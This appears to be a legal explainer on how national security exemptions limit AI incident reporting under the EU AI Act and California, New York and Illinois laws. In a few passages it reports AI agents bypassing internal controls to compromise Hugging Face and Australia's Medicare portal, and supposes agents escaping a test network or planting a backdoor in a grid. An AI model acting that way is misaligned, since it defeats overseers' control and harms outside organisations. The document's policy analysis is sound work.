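# National security exemptions in civilian AI incident reporting laws

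## What AI incident reporting laws require, and four ways national security limits them

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build or sell AI systems to tell a public authority when one of those systems causes serious harm or, in a few cases, threatens to. The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes two such duties. California passed its own law in 2025, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These are all civilian laws, and national security limits each of them. Depending on the law, a company may not have to report incidents involving military use, may file a report that the public cannot obtain, or may answer to a federal body instead of the state.

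The EU's AI Act can require a supplier to report a death caused by a flaw in a civilian AI system, but not one caused by the same flaw in a purely military system. Suppose a hospital and a military headquarters in the EU use systems built on the same commercial language model. The hospital's system ranks emergency patients by urgency. It puts a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue, and he dies. The headquarters' system ranks reports of enemy movement. It puts a column of refugees at the top of the list, and people die. If the hospital's system counts as "high-risk" under the Act, its supplier has to tell a national regulator within ten days. The supplier of the headquarters' system doesn't have to report the deaths, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the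 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text.

Even the hospital death might not have to be reported under the AI Act. Article 73 sets the reporting duty for high-risk systems, but its tenth paragraph, as printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, narrows that duty for medical devices and their safety components. Under the AI Act, their suppliers must report only breaches of fundamental rights, because deaths are covered by medical-device law, which has its own reporting rules. The rules that classify a system as high-risk also do not apply before December 2027.

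### What a reporting duty consists of

The AI Act defines several roles, and two matter most here. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the example, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Article 73 requires the provider to report, although the deadline can start when the deployer learns of the incident.

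A *general-purpose model* can do many different tasks and be built into many different products, often ones made by other companies. Article 55 covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones.

The American state laws use a different unit, the *frontier developer*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, together with its affiliates. New York uses the same thresholds. SB 53 does not require reports from hospitals, or from software firms that merely build on someone else's model. Every frontier developer must report, but the civil penalty of up to $1 million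 per violation applies only to large ones, so the act itself sets no fine for a small laboratory that trains a very big model and fails to report.

The laws also differ in which events trigger the duty to report. The AI Act covers a *serious incident*, defined as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The three state laws use *critical safety incident*, a narrower term focused on stolen models, loss of control and mass harm. One patient's death after an ordinary ranking error fits the European definition fairly easily, but it probably doesn't fit California's, since nobody lost control of the model.

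A law with a short reporting deadline can still produce very few reports if few incidents meet this trigger. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had bypassed internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all, because it arguably caused none of the harms on the Act's list. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. Fischer and Presta also find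 that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state definitions.

The laws differ on who receives incident reports. Article 73 sends them to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where the incident occurred, which must notify the Commission immediately. For many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, the amending regulation of July 2026 (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) requires the provider to report to the AI Office instead. The AI Office then informs the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be the country where the harm happened. In the United States, California chose its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and New York chose a new office inside its financial regulator. Illinois has two recipients, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts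 AI Safety Law* (2026). One is the attorney general, and the other is an agency that handles both emergency management and homeland security, so a "civilian authority" can also have a security role.

Deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, a developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. After one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, Fischer and Presta recount, the company waited a month to tell the government, and it later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Article 73 addresses such delays by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by a full one.

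The reports can contain little detail. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The Commission published a template for Article 55 reports in November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In California, Cal OES reviews the reports, and either it or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public may submit reports but have no right to read those filed by developers.

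### The laws and their dates

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National market surveillance authority; for some systems the AI Office | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
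| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market then, 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to police or a public safety agency if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
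| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has two relevant dates, though many reference pages still show only August 2026. The amending regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 73 itself was not postponed, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps it under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and on the natural reading no system is high-risk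 until the classification rules apply. Even then, systems already on the market stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, which could include a public hospital's, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In December 2026, only Article 55 and SB 53 can require a developer to file a report.

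### Four mechanisms

A *scope exclusion* exempts a use of AI from every duty in a law. The AI Act's military exclusion is the clearest example, and under it the headquarters' supplier has no duty to report an incident. SB 53 has no exclusion this broad, but it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. Under that wording, a confidentiality term in a defence contract could remove the duty to report, though how direct the conflict must be is an open question.

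A *definitional exclusion* keeps the developer under the law but narrows the list of events it must report. All three state laws base much of their reporting duty on catastrophic risk, which they define to exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". The same phrase appears in SB 53, in Wiley's account of the New York act and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. A company that supplies the Pentagon must still publish its safety framework and report other incidents, but it does not have to treat harm from the Pentagon's lawful use of its model as a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

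*Secrecy of the filed report* applies after the developer files. Officials can read the report, but the public cannot obtain it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describes an exemption for certain information under the Illinois act. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymized and aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise national security.

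*Diversion* moves the report, or the duty to make one, to a different body. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard, and does so, complies with the state's incident-reporting section even if the federal standard requires no report to California. New York's office has a similar power. In September 2026, CNA found that no federal system generally required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discovered it. A federal channel has been under construction since October and could make this route matter. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which sends the first warning to police or a public safety agency, is a milder case. New York still requires the ordinary report within 72 hours, but California's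 statute does not specify whether Cal OES must also get one.

Governments defend these exemptions on two grounds. The first is that adversaries read public reports, which is close to the California legislature's finding that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The second is that defence is a separate competence, which in the EU belongs to the member states. The first ground supports keeping a report secret, but only something like the second can justify never requiring one. The concern is that if nobody receives a report, nobody can learn from it, so a flaw that first appears in the headquarters can go on to harm patients in the hospital. The California legislature also called timely reporting "essential" for informing authorities of emerging risks, and the European Commission lists early detection among the aims of Article 73.

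### Two kinds of weapons-relevant incident

"Weapons-relevant incident" is a working term, not a legal one, and it covers two different things. The first is a failure of AI in a weapon or military operation, like the ranking error at the headquarters. The second is an incident in which civilian AI contributes to a weapon or an attack, as when a chatbot guides a user through producing a pathogen or a commercial agent breaks into a power company's network.

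Exclusions of scope and definition are the main limits on civilian incident reporting for military AI. Where they apply, no civilian report exists, so the rules on who may read one hardly matter. Any record of the incident stays with the armed forces or the contractor.

Civilian AI that helps people make or use weapons is one of the main risks the state laws address. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks begins with expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, followed by cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. No military exclusion applies to these cases, but the laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. If police arrest someone who used a chatbot to plan a weapon before he has made anything, there is no death, injury or damage, and so probably neither a serious incident in the EU nor a critical safety incident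 in California. If the harm does occur, the developer has to report it, but who finds out then depends on secrecy and diversion.

Some events would belong to both kinds. For example, an intelligence service might run agents on a commercial model, and the agents might leave their test network and attack a civilian company. The operation began as a national security use. The developer's duty to report the attack would depend on whether it still counts as "exclusively" a national security use under the AI Act, or as "lawful activity" under the state laws.

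## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes from every duty in the Act. The exclusion has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German commission on workplace-safety standards. Most of the hard cases depend on the meaning of "exclusively", which the Act does not define.

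### The three paragraphs of Article 2(3)

Under the exclusion's opening paragraph, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply in areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body a state entrusts with the work. Much of this restates a limit that would exist anyway, because the EU can act only where its treaties give it power. It also gives companies no way to tell which products are excluded. But a government whose intelligence service used a system that failed the "exclusively" test could still rely on the paragraph to argue that a reporting duty would interfere with its national security powers.

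The second paragraph contains the exclusion that matters most in practice. It exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they serve only military, defence or national security ends, and it applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing on the market means first supplying a system commercially in the EU, whether as a download, a cloud service or part of a physical product. Putting into service includes an organisation's first use of a system it built for itself, so the exclusion also covers software an army writes in-house. Because of the words "in so far", the Act can still apply to other uses of the same system.

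The exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest official reading of it. They concern the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, but Article 2(3) limits both the bans and the reporting duties. In the Commission's view, the exclusion depends on the system's purpose and how people use it. On this reading, the Act does not cover a private contractor that identifies faces in a crowd for an intelligence agency, but it does cover an army that uses its software for disaster relief. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation.

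The Act normally covers foreign companies if their AI systems' output is used in the EU. The third paragraph excludes systems that have not been sold or installed in the EU, as long as their output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, an American firm might use AI to analyse satellite images on its own servers and send the results to a European defence ministry. The exclusion covers the firm's system while the results serve only those purposes, but it no longer applies if the ministry starts sharing them with the customs service.

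### The reasons in Recital 24

The numbered recitals at the front of an EU law set out the legislators' reasons. They are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives separate grounds for excluding military and defence uses and for excluding national security uses. Both start from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

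The recital also justifies excluding military and defence uses on the ground that defence policy is subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the context of lethal force and other military activities. It justifies the national security exclusion by the operational needs of security work and the specific national rules that apply to it. The defence justification fits a targeting tool much better than an army's payroll software, but Article 2(3) contains no definition of "military" or "defence" that would separate them. Neither justification provides a substitute for incident reports. The laws of war restrict whom an army may attack, but they do not require a manufacturer to tell a product-safety regulator that its software malfunctioned, and national security rules differ between member states.

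Under Recital 24, the Act applies to a military or national security system if someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. The recital's examples are civilian or humanitarian work, law enforcement and public security. Whoever uses the system for the new purpose should then make sure that it complies. The Act does not apply, however, to an army's use of a system that a company sold for civilian purposes.

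A company may also sell one system for both military and civilian purposes from the start. The Act covers such a "dual-use" system and its provider must comply, but armed forces and security services remain free to use it for their own work. Under the recital's reading of "exclusively", a product can fail the test because the company sells it to everyone, while a particular customer's use of it is still exclusively military.

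### Applying the exclusion to three systems

To find out whether someone must report an incident, a lawyer could work through the text in this order:

1. Does anyone supply the system or put it into service in the EU? If not, and people in the EU use its output only for the excluded purposes, the Act does not apply.
2. For which purposes did the provider supply it? If all of them were military, defence or national security purposes, the system starts outside the Act. A single other purpose brings it inside.
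3. What were people using the system for when the incident happened? Civilian use of a military system brings it into the Act, whereas military use of a civilian system is outside.
4. Does the system count as high-risk, and do the high-risk rules apply yet? If not, Article 73 imposes no reporting duty even on a system inside the Act.
5. Who is the provider at that moment? Article 73 binds the provider, and a user who changes a system's purpose can become one.

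The exclusion covers a targeting tool that a company sells only to armed forces, because every purpose for which the company supplies it is military. If the tool marks a school as an ammunition store and an air force bombs the school, the AI Act does not require anyone to report the deaths. The same is true if the tool malfunctions during training and kills a soldier, or if a private contractor operates it on the army's behalf. The exclusion would no longer apply if the army used the tool to help police track a suspect, because that is law enforcement.

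Suppose a company sells the same drone-vision system to an army and a border police force. Border policing is ordinarily law enforcement or public security work, so selling to the police brings the system under the Act. In a similar example from the European Commission, a company that offers remote facial recognition for both law enforcement and national security must comply as the provider of a dual-use system. The drone system is probably high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists border-control systems that detect, recognise or identify people.

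From 2 December 2027, the company would have to report a serious incident that occurred when police used its system. If the police called off a rescue because the system mistook a swimmer for debris, and the swimmer drowned, the company would report to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. If the company had also developed the general-purpose model the system is built on, it would report to the AI Office instead, under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That amending law makes an exception for certain systems that border authorities provide, but not for systems that a company sells to them.

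The Act is much less clear about whether the company must report if the army's drone makes the same kind of mistake and soldiers shoot a civilian. The company is the provider of a system covered by the Act, and under Recital 24 providers of dual-use systems should comply, which would include reporting. But Article 2(3) excludes the system "in so far" as it is used exclusively for military purposes, which describes the army's use. The Commission's paragraphs on dual-use systems do not address incidents. Requiring a report would better serve the purpose of Article 73, since the police fly the same software and could encounter the same fault. Not requiring one is closer to the words "in so far", and governments would probably prefer it because a report could reveal details of an operation. In either case, the Act does not require the army to tell the company what happened, so the company may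 never learn of the incident.

The company could also avoid the problem by selling the army a separate version. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects that suppliers serving both markets will need at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The Act would then not cover incidents in the army's version, even if both versions contained the same faulty code. It is unclear how different the two versions would have to be.

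The last example is a military system that an army lends to a civil protection agency after a flood. The army normally uses it to find vehicles in drone footage, and the agency uses it to decide where to send rescue boats. Recital 24 names humanitarian purposes and covers temporary use, so the system falls under the Act for as long as the agency uses it for the rescue. The agency, as the user, should ensure that it complies. In the Commission's view, the agency has nothing to fix if the system already complies, but someone has to verify this before the new use begins, which may be difficult in the hours after a flood.

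Whether anyone has to report a death depends first on how the agency uses the system. Software that only maps the water is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 73 does not require a report. Software that ranks the places that need boats probably is high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them.

In that case the duty most likely falls on the agency. Under Article 25, which the Commission quotes in its guidelines, a user becomes a system's provider by changing its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This rule would make the agency a provider, although it is not certain that the rule was meant for a system that was outside the Act when the manufacturer sold it. If the army sent its own operators to run the system, the army would probably be the user, and the duty could fall on it instead.

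The agency might also know very little about the system. In such cases, the Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to hand over documentation and tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A defence manufacturer could include this condition in its standard contract. The agency would then have to report what went wrong without having a right under this rule to the information that would explain it.

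### Whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models

The second and third paragraphs of Article 2(3) exclude only "AI systems", the products that people use, not the general-purpose models they are built on. Recital 24 also refers only to systems. But Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models" made solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8), on work done before a product reaches the market, also mentions both. The ordinary inference is that the military exclusion does not cover models.

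There is also a reasonable argument that the exclusion covers models. The opening paragraph of Article 2(3) protects member states' national security powers from the whole Act, including its rules on models. If the exclusion covered only systems, the AI Office might ask for incident reports about a very capable model that a company had trained solely for one country's intelligence service, and that country's government would surely object. In its guidelines, the European Commission discusses Article 2(3) only in relation to systems, which leaves the question open. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but not Article 2(3).

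Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines whether the Act covers AI that a developer uses only inside its own company. Pistillo considers arguments for and against, based on Articles 2(1), 2(6) and 2(8), and offers several possible readings. If the Act does not cover internal use, a developer that ran an unreleased model on its own computers for a defence contract might escape the reporting duty without relying on Article 2(3).

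The dispute about wording does not affect a commercial model that a defence ministry uses. The provider supplied the model to the general market, so the model would fail the "exclusively" test even if Article 2(3) covered models. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk therefore keeps its duties under Article 55, including the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The ministry's use of a product built on the model can still be outside the Act.

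It is less clear whether the provider must report an incident that happens inside the ministry. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, and the ministry's system is excluded, so a provider could argue that no serious incident has occurred in the Act's sense. But Article 55 applies to the model, and a fault in the model can cause the same harm in a hospital as in a military headquarters. The case for reporting seems strongest when the provider finds the fault through its own testing and can describe it without mentioning the ministry. It is weaker when everything the provider knows comes from a secret operation. If the ministry runs the model on an isolated network, the provider may not learn of the incident at all.

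It is even harder to say whether the Act applies to a version adapted for one armed force. If the changes are extensive enough to create a new model, and the company supplies it only for military purposes, the answer depends on whether the exclusion in Article 2(3) covers models.

Accidents also raise the question of whether "exclusively" describes only a system's purpose and use, or also its effects. When an intelligence service's AI agents escape their test network and attack a civilian company, the harm is civilian, but the service did not intend the attack. Because the exclusion depends on purpose and use, the service's system probably stays outside the Act under the Commission's approach. If the agents ran on a commercial model, the model's provider would keep its Article 55 duties, though it would again be uncertain whether the event is reportable.

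### How the exclusion grew

In the Commission's 2021 proposal, the exclusion was a single sentence that covered only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that seven other civil society groups endorsed, prints this text beside the first revision by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission's draft recital also limited the exclusion to uses within the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy.

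Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, added "or national security" to the exclusion. Its draft recital introduced the argument that international law is the better framework for lethal force. The recital also contained an early form of the change-of-use rule, under which a system developed exclusively for military purposes would fall under the Act if someone used it for any other purpose.

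The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, Parliament endorsed its own on 14 June 2023, and negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to the chronology in European Sources Online. Vogiatzoglou dates the present Article 2(3) to the final stages of those negotiations. By then the exclusion covered "defence" as well as military and national security purposes, applied to private companies as well as public bodies, and extended to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. The final text kept the word "exclusively" from the Commission's original proposal, without which a company could have exempted a product from the Act by finding one military customer.

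The exclusion's wording on private companies predates the AI Act. In October 2020 the Court of Justice limited what governments could do through private firms in the name of national security. Vogiatzoglou describes how member states responded in 2021 by proposing a broad exception for both public and private bodies in a planned regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. The AI Act repeats that exception's wording almost exactly.

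### The conflict with the Court of Justice

The Court decided two cases on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British security agencies that obtained communications data in bulk from telecoms companies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required such companies to keep data about their customers. Governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because national security was their own responsibility. The Court accepted that each state defines its essential security interests, but held that a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security.

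According to Vogiatzoglou, the Court also ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. If a state instead places obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, the EU rules apply and the Court can review the state's measures.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military, defence and national security activities regardless of the type of entity carrying them out. According to Vogiatzoglou, this arguably contradicts the Court of Justice's case law, which ranks above an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act. If so, the Court could read the exclusion more narrowly than it is written, and the Act might then apply to a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The Commission's guidelines quote the limiting sentence from *Privacy International* but also state that the exclusion may cover private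 operators, and these two positions are hard to reconcile.

The reply starts from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which Recital 24 relies on. National security "remains the sole responsibility" of the member states, and the treaty contains no exception for work that a state contracts out. A state that hires a company to analyse intelligence is still protecting its own security.

The origins of the two cases also support the reply. In both, an EU directive already governed the telecoms companies, and governments wanted their own measures excluded from it. With the AI Act, the EU legislature itself chose not to regulate these systems. The Court did not decide in 2020 how much the legislature may leave out of a new law. The case law is therefore a stronger argument against a government that stretches the exclusion, for example by relabelling a police system as a national security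 one, than against the exclusion itself.

Even if the critics got every change they want, few incidents involving weapons would have to be reported. Annex III has headings for biometrics, policing and border control, but none for weapons. A contractor's targeting tool would fall under the Act but in most cases would still not be high-risk, so Article 73 would not require a report. The changes would have a much greater effect on contractors that supply facial recognition or other surveillance systems to security services.

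### The missing boundary between national and public security

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and its co-signatories began their objections to the draft by pointing out that nobody had defined "military purposes". The treaty provisions on foreign and security policy mention military assets, military advice and operations with "military or defence implications", but define none of these. The groups asked whether the exclusion would cover a company that developed a military product on its own initiative, before any government had ordered it. They also raised the case of a peacekeeping force using facial recognition on civilians.

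The exclusion in Article 2(3) applies regardless of the type of entity, so a company that develops a product solely for military buyers can rely on it before receiving an order. Recital 24 lists humanitarian work as a purpose that is not excluded, so the Act should cover AI used in an army's relief mission. The recital does not list peacekeeping, which could fall inside or outside the Act because it can involve both combat and policing.

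The groups opposed any general exclusion for national security. They argued that the Act's requirements are fairly basic and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure, so dropping them risks putting unreliable software into the most sensitive settings. They also feared that governments could bring back uses of AI that the Act bans, such as live facial recognition in public places, by declaring a national security purpose. Their counter-proposal would have limited the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the EU's foreign and security policy. It would also have required national security exemptions to be necessary and proportionate, and to leave other EU law in force.

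Their most practical objection was that developers cannot tell in advance whether a product will be used for national security or law enforcement. The same software can help investigate a drug gang or a bomb threat. The groups pointed to Pegasus, NSO Group's phone spyware. It was nominally a national security product, but authorities allegedly also used it for law enforcement, and its abuse led to human rights violations in many countries.

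The Court's definition of national security does not make it much easier to distinguish from public security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court described national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against activities such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise the country. Vogiatzoglou shows that EU legislation describes public security in similar words, referring to the functioning of institutions and the survival of the population. The Court separates the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat. Vogiatzoglou takes this to mean that a national security threat is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a public security threat is general and permanent. A company cannot apply that distinction when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

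The European Commission says that road safety and the administration of justice are not matters of national security. It also says that the Act applies to police work, even when the aim is to prevent threats to public security, and to the activities of EU agencies such as Europol and the border agency Frontex. According to the Commission, the Act does not apply when national security agencies, or private firms working for them, gather intelligence.

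These points help least in counter-terrorism, where police and intelligence services often work together. Suppose that a facial recognition system wrongly identifies a commuter as a bomber, and officers shoot him. If the police were using the system for law enforcement, its provider would have to report the death once the high-risk rules apply. If an intelligence service was using it for national security, the exclusion would probably cover it. In a joint operation, the system could be serving both purposes, and the provider would have to decide whether the exclusion applied within the ten days Article 73 allows for reporting a death.

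Companies therefore apply the test to themselves before any authority does, and a company that wrongly decides it is excluded may send authorities nothing that would reveal the mistake. National authorities and the Commission can challenge such decisions, but Vogiatzoglou expects approaches to differ considerably between member states until the Court hears a case.

Vogiatzoglou suggests that the exclusion may matter less than its critics fear. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build their own AI, and useful products tend to start with commercial suppliers, which might not find it profitable to develop a separate system just to avoid the Act. If so, many military systems will come from dual-use suppliers that remain subject to the Act. It would then be more important to settle whether those suppliers must report incidents in military use, which neither the Act nor the Commission's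 guidelines make clear.

### South Korea and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, similarly excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, but only where a presidential decree specifies it. A Korean company therefore has less room to decide for itself that a product is exempt. The Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, excludes national defence entirely. It lets states choose whether to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights. Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that even this national security exemption is hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope. The European Convention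 binds all EU member states, so they can still be liable for a security service's use of AI when the AI Act does not require anyone to report it.

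## The EU's serious-incident duties and the weapons-relevant events they miss

Under the EU AI Act, a civilian chatbot can help someone plan a chemical attack without its provider having to tell any authority, even though the military exclusion in Article 2(3) does not apply. The Act's reporting duties cover only serious incidents, which Article 3(49) limits to events that have already caused harm. The duties also apply only to providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models.

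### What makes an incident "serious"

An incident is serious under Article 3(49) only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to life or health, to critical infrastructure, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment. A disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

Article 73 required the Commission to publish guidance on these terms by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* still has blanks where examples should go, and the final text may differ. The draft covers only high-risk systems, but it shows how the Commission reads a definition that the duty for general-purpose models also uses.

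The draft confirms that the Act doesn't require anyone to report an incident that isn't serious. It also cites the OECD's distinction between an AI incident, which causes harm, and an AI hazard, which could cause harm but hasn't. If police arrest a would-be poisoner before he has made anything, the case is a hazard in this sense. So is a test in which a model produces a workable recipe for a nerve agent.

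If the poisoner kills people, the provider still has to decide whether its system "led to" the deaths. The Commission's draft applies a "but for" test, which treats the system as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without it. Indirect causes count, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The words "in its concrete form" weaken any argument by the provider that the poisoner would have found the same instructions in a textbook, because a later or less deadly attack would not have been the same harm.

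The draft also limits causation to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit probably doesn't help the provider of a leading model. The Act already requires such providers to address the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026), so they could hardly claim that this misuse was unforeseeable.

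For cyberattacks, the most restrictive word in the definition is "irreversible". Suppose an AI agent shuts down a regional electricity grid and engineers restore power two days later. In the Commission's draft, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, someone must rebuild physical infrastructure, essential records are lost for good, or a substation would take years to replace. A two-day blackout doesn't meet that standard, so it would be a serious incident only if it caused one of the other listed harms, such as the death of a patient on a home ventilator. An agent that only copied the grid's control plans and left itself a way back in would cause no listed harm, although a foreign military might find the plans and the access more useful than the blackout.

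The other two categories, harm to property and infringements of fundamental rights, are unlikely to cover these events. The draft treats harm to property as serious when it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose, and says the loss should always exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test suits a burnt-out machine much better than a compromised computer network. For fundamental rights, the draft would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with protected rights on a large scale.

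### Why Article 73 rarely covers help with weapons

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report once it has established that the system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, a serious incident. If someone has died, suspecting that the system caused the death is enough, and the limit is ten days instead of the usual 15.

The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The national authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. Under the Commission's draft, a deployer is expected to alert the provider within 24 hours. If the provider can't be reached, the reporting duty passes to the deployer.

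None of this applies in practice until the postponed classification rules take effect, in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even after those dates, an ordinary chatbot will normally fall outside Article 73 because it is not high-risk. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU product-safety law covers and that needs an outside assessment, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control or the operation of critical infrastructure. A general chatbot meets neither condition, and Annex III does not list technical advice about weapons.

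Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. A customer who builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose chatbot may therefore create a high-risk system, but the chatbot does not become high-risk by telling a user how to culture anthrax.

High-risk systems that run critical infrastructure are more relevant to weapons because an attacker may target them. But where other EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on a provider, Article 73(9) limits that provider's reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this limit to systems for electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure. It gives software that systematically cuts power to low-income areas as an example of what remains reportable. If a hacker made the same software cut power to everyone, the provider might have nothing to report under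 the Act.

The draft is inconsistent on this point. In an earlier passage, an operational disruption that a company has reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. Under the later passage, the company would have to report only fundamental-rights breaches.

Civilian authorities would still hear about many such attacks through NIS2. The directive requires essential and important companies to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The grid operator sends these reports to a national cybersecurity response team or another competent authority, but it may know only that someone broke into its network, not that an AI agent did it or which company built the model.

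According to the draft, Article 73 does not cover AI components in cars, aircraft and ships, because those sectors have their own safety rules. A fault in the software that steers a civilian aircraft would therefore be reported through aviation channels.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

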